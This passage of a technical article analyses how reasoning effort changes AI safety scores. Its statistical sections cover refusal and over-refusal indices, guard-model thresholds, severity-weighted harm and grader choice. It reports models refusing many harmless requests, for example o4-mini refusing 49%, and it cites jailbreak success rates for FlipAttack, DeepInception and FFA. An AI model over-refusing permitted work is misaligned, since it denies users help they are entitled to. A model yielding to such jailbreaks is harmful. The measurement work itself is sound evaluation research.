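| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off, low, high, max | 85.53%, 91.40%, 93.33%, 92.63% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | low, high, max | 82.46%, 87.89%, 93.68% |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | 82.98%, 90.96%, 94.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reduced, default | 92.54%, 91.58% |

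Sol gained 25 points between no reasoning and low effort, and only four more between low and max. A sweep starting at low effort would have missed most of this change. The sweep by Wu and colleagues similarly left out the step from no reasoning to 100 tokens.

Sol's score dipped at xhigh and DeepSeek's at max. MiniMax M3's results also changed direction, with the model choosing the person or animal in 44.21% of answers with thinking disabled, 46.32% at low effort and 5.09% in its adaptive mode. Claude Sonnet 5's results barely changed, even though its reduced setting both disabled thinking and lowered the effort level.

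Sonnet 5's effort setting did matter on a second test. Li and colleagues chose eight scenes where models often put the person or animal first, and asked the model to assess the risk to each side before choosing. In conversations where Sonnet 5 correctly rated the person or animal as at lower risk, it still dealt with them first 39% of the time at the reduced setting and 19% at the default.

Thinking had the opposite effect on Qwen3.5-27B, raising the same figure from 23% to 58%. On the full set of 285 prompts, however, thinking lowered the model's share of such choices from 47% to 28%, so the direction of the effect depended on the task and the choice of prompts. In a related experiment on the eight scenes, Li and colleagues cut Qwen's reasoning traces after 64, 128 or 256 tokens. The model then put the person or animal first in 28% to 38% of answers, compared with 66% after complete traces.

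One likely reason is that longer traces give the model more chances to state a general rule, such as that living beings come before property. When Li and colleagues inserted a sentence stating such a rule into the traces of four models, such choices rose by 19 to 38 points. On most of the 285 prompts, extra reasoning evidently brought out the physical facts more than the rule.

### Testing for a reversal

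The dips in the ProtectionBench scores might be real or just noise. Treating the 1,140 answers at each setting as independent would understate the noise, because the four answers to one prompt tend to agree. With no reasoning, Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of its answers. If those answers were independent, at least one of the four would do so on 77% of prompts, but this happened on only 35%. Repeating each prompt therefore added little information about Sol's overall score, and the correct margin of error is nearly twice the one for independent answers.

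An evaluator can again compare two settings prompt by prompt, as with refusals, but four answers per prompt allow fractional differences. If one of the four answers puts the dog first at high effort and two do at xhigh, the difference for that prompt is 0.25. The average of these differences is the overall change, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of prompts.

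Li and colleagues don't list the differences, but their published figures do set a lower limit on the standard error. They give the share of prompts on which a model's four answers were mixed. Mixed answers split either three to one or two to two. Even the three-to-one split implies a variance of at least 1/4 for a single answer and 1/16 for the average of four. If *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of mixed prompts at the two settings, randomness in the answers alone gives

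$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sqrt{M_1+M_2}}{4n}$$

Sol gave mixed answers to 21 prompts at high effort and 31 at xhigh, so the standard error is at least √52 divided by 1,140, or 0.63 points, and the 95% margin is at least 1.2 points. The table applies this calculation to every increase in effort that made a model choose the person or animal more often.

| Step | Rise in person-or-animal choices | Mixed prompts | Smallest possible margin |
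|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high to xhigh | 0.7 points | 21 and 31 | 1.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | 0.6 points | 29 and 29 | 1.3 points |
| MiniMax M3, disabled to low | 2.1 points | 214 and 207 | 3.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reduced to default | 0.4 points | 33 and 42 | 1.5 points |

All four rises are smaller than the smallest possible margin, so none is distinguishable from chance. MiniMax's 41-point fall from low to adaptive and Sol's 25-point gain from none to low are far too large to be this kind of noise. Sol's rise from 96.32% at medium to 97.37% at high is doubtful, because its person-or-animal choices fell by 1.2 points, which equals the smallest possible margin.

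Prompts from the same family may also change together. An average family accounts for 1/34 of the prompts, or 2.9% of the score. If Sol completely changed its answer to a single scenario, its score could rise by as much as it did between low and medium effort. The real margin is therefore probably wider than the one in the table. Li and colleagues allow for families in the confidence intervals for their other main comparisons, but they give no intervals with the effort results. Someone with the full data could calculate them as follows:

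1. Calculate the difference between the two settings for every prompt.
2. Draw 34 families at random, allowing the same family to come up more than once, and keep all the prompts in each.
3. Average the differences over the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range includes zero, the data don't establish a reversal. Even a range that excludes zero can mislead when an evaluator has searched many steps for a dip. The eight models with adjustable reasoning together have 17 steps between neighbouring settings. If effort had no effect at any step and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant reversal would still be 35%. An evaluator who notices a dip between two settings should therefore rerun both on new families and test only that pair.

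## Refusal, over-refusal and severity: how scoring changes the result

On Anthropic's harder prompts, thinking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers and lowered its over-refusal rate. Thinking therefore looks harmful if an evaluator scores only harmful requests and helpful if they score only harmless ones. Neither score shows whether the model got worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just became less cautious.

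### Discrimination and caution

Signal detection theory distinguishes a model that refuses more readily from one that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model gives every request a hidden danger score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more of both. The model discriminates better only if the two sets of scores move further apart.

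The discrimination index d′ is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations, assuming that both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so *z*(0.9) is 1.28, *z*(0.8) is 0.84, *z*(0.2) is −0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28.

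Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests at low effort, and 90% and 20% at high effort. Its d′ is 2.12 at both levels (0.84 + 1.28 at low effort, 1.28 + 0.84 at high effort). Both refusal rates rose by ten points, but the model is no better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

We can roughly do this calculation with Anthropic's figures if we count every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a d′ of 3.81 with thinking off and 3.75 with it on, so thinking mostly made it less cautious. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ rises from 3.34 to 3.75, which suggests that thinking improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

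Youden's J is a simpler index that subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones (*J* = *H* − *F*). Both settings in the invented example score 0.70. But J falls when a model becomes extremely cautious, even if its discrimination stays the same. A model that refuses 97% of harmful and 40% of harmless requests has a d′ of 2.13 but a J of only 0.57.

Either index shows when a model refuses almost everything. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts but had a J of 0.038. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the highest J, 0.787.

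### Counting over-refusal

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) argues that counting over-refusal reverses the safety ranking of reasoning models and instruction models, which answer without a visible trace. The manuscript is an anonymous preprint, listed as under review for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. It disputes *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models which, according to the manuscript, found reasoning models generally safer on attack success rate alone.

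The main comparison covers 17 models, including five same-family pairs. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench. The table gives the average rates, with the reasoning model first in each cell. The d′ values are calculated from those rates.

| Reasoning / instruction model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J | d′ |
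|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 0.71 / 0.54 | 2.12 / 1.48 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 0.74 / 0.72 | 2.52 / 2.56 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 0.47 / 0.83 | 1.78 / 2.76 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 0.43 / 0.65 | 1.33 / 2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 0.52 / 0.65 | 1.62 / 2.35 |

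Of the 17 models, o4-mini ranks third by refusals of harmful requests but sixteenth by J, while GPT-4.1 Mini moves from seventh to first. Extra caution alone doesn't explain o4-mini's poor J, because its d′ is also lower.

However, only this pair changes order. The manuscript claims the same reversal for Qwen3 and Gemini, but in its own figures their instruction models already refuse more harmful requests. Averaged over the five pairs, reasoning models refuse 87.8% of harmful requests and instruction models refuse 87.0%. Reasoning models also refuse 30.4% of harmless requests, compared with 19.4% for instruction models. The two groups are therefore nearly tied on harmful requests alone, but instruction models score better when over-refusal is counted.

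Whether o4-mini or GPT-4.1 Mini is preferable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, o4-mini would refuse 60 more of the harmful ones and 420 more of the harmless ones than GPT-4.1 Mini, or seven wrongful refusals for every harmful answer it prevents. Someone who considers a harmful answer more than seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal should choose o4-mini. If harmless requests were ten times as common as harmful ones, that threshold would be 70 times.

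The choice of harmless prompts also matters. OR-Bench's are designed to resemble harmful ones. A small test instead used 25 harmless prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, along with 25 harmful ones from HarmBench, and both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini had a perfect J of 1.00.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of more reasoning within one model, because the models in each pair also differ in training. Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within the same models, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

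### Detection at low false-positive rates

The operator of a guard model can choose the threshold at which the model flags content. In *Reasoning's Razor* (EACL 2026), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether reasoning helps. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and used the probability it assigned to the label "Unsafe" as the score.

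| Measure, averaged over the safety tests | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall with at most 1% false positives | 40.0% | 13.8% |

At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items. At that rate, a service handling a million messages, 10,000 of them harmful, would block about 151,000 harmless ones. Tightening the threshold to allow only 1% false positives would reduce this to 9,900, but the classifier would then catch only 1,380 harmful messages, compared with 4,000 without reasoning.

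Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, so the classifier's mistakes look as certain as its correct detections, and raising the threshold can't easily separate them. They also stopped the reasoning after every token and recorded the score. For a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%.

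They report a similar average rise across safe items that the classifier wrongly flagged. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected items whose final scores were high. Their plots of all the scores avoid this problem and show more extreme values with reasoning.

Reasoning did not always improve accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the safety tests fell from 80.0% without reasoning to 77.7% with it. The loss of recall was smaller when the researchers allowed 3% or 5% false positives.

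This result limits what a single F1 score or d′ can show. Sreedhar and colleagues found that guard models needed little reasoning to reach a good F1 score, but this finding doesn't establish how the guards would compare at a 1% false positive rate. The reasoning classifier's average rates give a d′ of 1.76 at the default threshold and 1.24 at the strict one. These values would be equal if the classifier's scores had the normal distributions that d′ assumes.

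### Frequency and severity

So far, every harmful answer has counted equally. Expected harm also takes account of how damaging the answers are:

$$\text{Expected harm} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{mean severity of compliant answers}$$

Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests at low effort, and those answers have a mean severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At high effort, it complies with 30%, but mean severity rises to 0.8. Expected harm per request rises from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, although the model refuses more often. This calculation assumes that an answer scored 0.8 is 1.6 times as damaging as one scored 0.5.

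Mean severity among harmful answers can rise even when no answer has become worse. Suppose 20 of the 40 harmful answers at low effort have a severity of 0.2 and the other 20 have a severity of 0.8. If the only change at higher effort is that ten of the mild answers become refusals, mean severity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while expected harm falls from 0.20 to 0.18.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, separate the likelihood of a successful attack from its severity. In their mathematical model, the harm of a text depends on how dangerous its topics are and how much detail it gives. Expected harm is the share of content the language model permits that people would consider dangerous, multiplied by the average harm of that dangerous content. They argue that reasoning reduces the dangerous share but increases its average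 harm.

The assumptions largely determine the directions of both effects. In the proof, each step of reasoning can reclassify permitted content as dangerous, but never dangerous content as permitted. Mao and colleagues found models doing the latter when they recognised a harmful request and then reasoned their way to answering it. The proof also does not determine which effect is larger.

To measure severity, Lu and colleagues had judges compare answers from a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model and choose the more harmful and specific one. They divided the reasoning model's wins by its losses, splitting draws equally, so a ratio above 1 means its answers were judged worse more often. Ten of the eleven ratios were above 1, though some only slightly. The highest, 1.73, came from human judges comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

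The exception was QwQ, whose ratio of 0.77 Lu and colleagues attribute to its many partly refused answers. The comparison therefore mixes severity with willingness to answer. They also cite a ratio of 9.38 from an automated safety score as evidence that o1 is more harmful than GPT-4o, but by their own definition a ratio above 1 on that score means o1 is safer.

In some fields, a separate test can check whether an answer would work. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and used computational tests to estimate whether the results were biologically plausible and toxic. Refusal rate did not predict this risk, which depended mainly on the models' biological ability. If more reasoning makes a model more capable in such a field, the risk could rise while its refusal rate stays the same.

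### Strict graders, lenient graders and partial answers

Lu and colleagues' data also show how much the definition of success matters. Their lenient score counts every prompt the model answers, while their strict score counts only answers that GPT-4 rates 5 out of 5 for harm. The table gives both scores for three published jailbreaks, again with the reasoning model first.

| Jailbreak | Models | Lenient success rate | Strict success rate |
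|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | QwQ / Qwen2.5-32B | 79.4% / 81.7% | 37.4% / 25.4% |
| FFA | DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 90.2% / 98.0% | 28.5% / 28.3% |
| DeepInception | o1 / GPT-4o | 59.2% / 69.4% | 27.0% / 59.1% |

On FlipAttack, QwQ looks marginally safer than Qwen2.5-32B under the lenient score but clearly less safe under the strict one. Under the strict score, R1's advantage on FFA disappears, while o1's advantage on DeepInception triples.

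The threshold can also change the shape of a safety curve. In this invented sweep of 100 harmful requests, a partial answer scores 0.2 for severity and a full answer scores 1.

| Effort | Refusals | Partial answers | Full answers | Lenient success rate | Strict success rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Medium | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 0.30 |
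| High | 65 | 15 | 20 | 35% | 20% | 0.23 |

The lenient curve falls steadily, so more effort looks safer. The strict curve rises at medium effort, because many partial answers become full ones, and then dips. Fu and colleagues' gpt-oss sweep used this kind of strict score.

Crude graders can distort refusal rates even more. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, a keyword search for stock refusal phrases gave refusal rates on harmful requests of 96% for GPT-5 Mini and 64% for DeepSeek R1. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rates were 60% and 85%. The keyword figures come from one run and the others are averages of three, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap. GPT-4o-mini, though, was the least accurate of three graders that the study checked against reference labels.

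A grader can also mistake a harmful subject for harmful help. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models that read images, rejected the guard model WildGuard as a grader because it flagged answers that only restated a dangerous topic. If longer reasoning makes a model discuss a danger more before declining, such a grader could count more attacks as successful at high effort. The study's chosen grader, gpt-5-mini, wrongly flagged 5% and missed 23% when compared with human labels. The study checked the grader's refusal labels separately, since a grader that recognises harm accurately may still misjudge refusals.

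### Truncated answers

When the output limit cuts off an answer halfway through a set of instructions, a lenient grader may count it as a success and a strict one as a failure. If the limit stays fixed while the reasoning budget grows, reasoning traces use up more of it and more answers end early, so the choice of grader affects high-effort results most.

Truncation can also look like a change in caution. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests at every effort level. At high effort, truncation leaves a fifth of its other answers empty, and the grader counts these as refusals. The measured refusal rate rises to 76% on harmful requests and 28% on harmless ones. J falls from 0.60 to 0.48, although the model would have refused the same requests with a higher token limit.

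Truncation can also distort comparisons between models. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* allowed instruction models 500 output tokens and reasoning models 4,000, including the trace. Its grader had to label every answer as either a refusal or compliance, with no category for an empty answer. The manuscript doesn't report how many answers reached either limit, so readers can't tell whether truncation affected the comparison.

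### The smallest useful set of scores

Some studies already report several scores side by side. *RISA* (2026), which adjusts when models refuse, gives separate rates for correct refusals, over-refusals, strictly unsafe compliance and safe helpfulness, and averages two graders for unsafe compliance. A sweep over reasoning budgets or effort levels should report at least these scores at every setting:

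- Refusal rate on harmful requests and over-refusal rate on harmless requests that look similar. Readers can calculate J and d′ from these.
- Attack success rate, with the definition of success and whether the grade covers the trace as well as the answer.
- Expected harm, averaged over all harmful requests with refusals counted as zero, along with the severity scale.
- The share of empty or cut-off answers, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

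People should check a sample of the grader's labels at each setting. A sweep of a guard model should also include recall at the false-positive rate its operator can tolerate.
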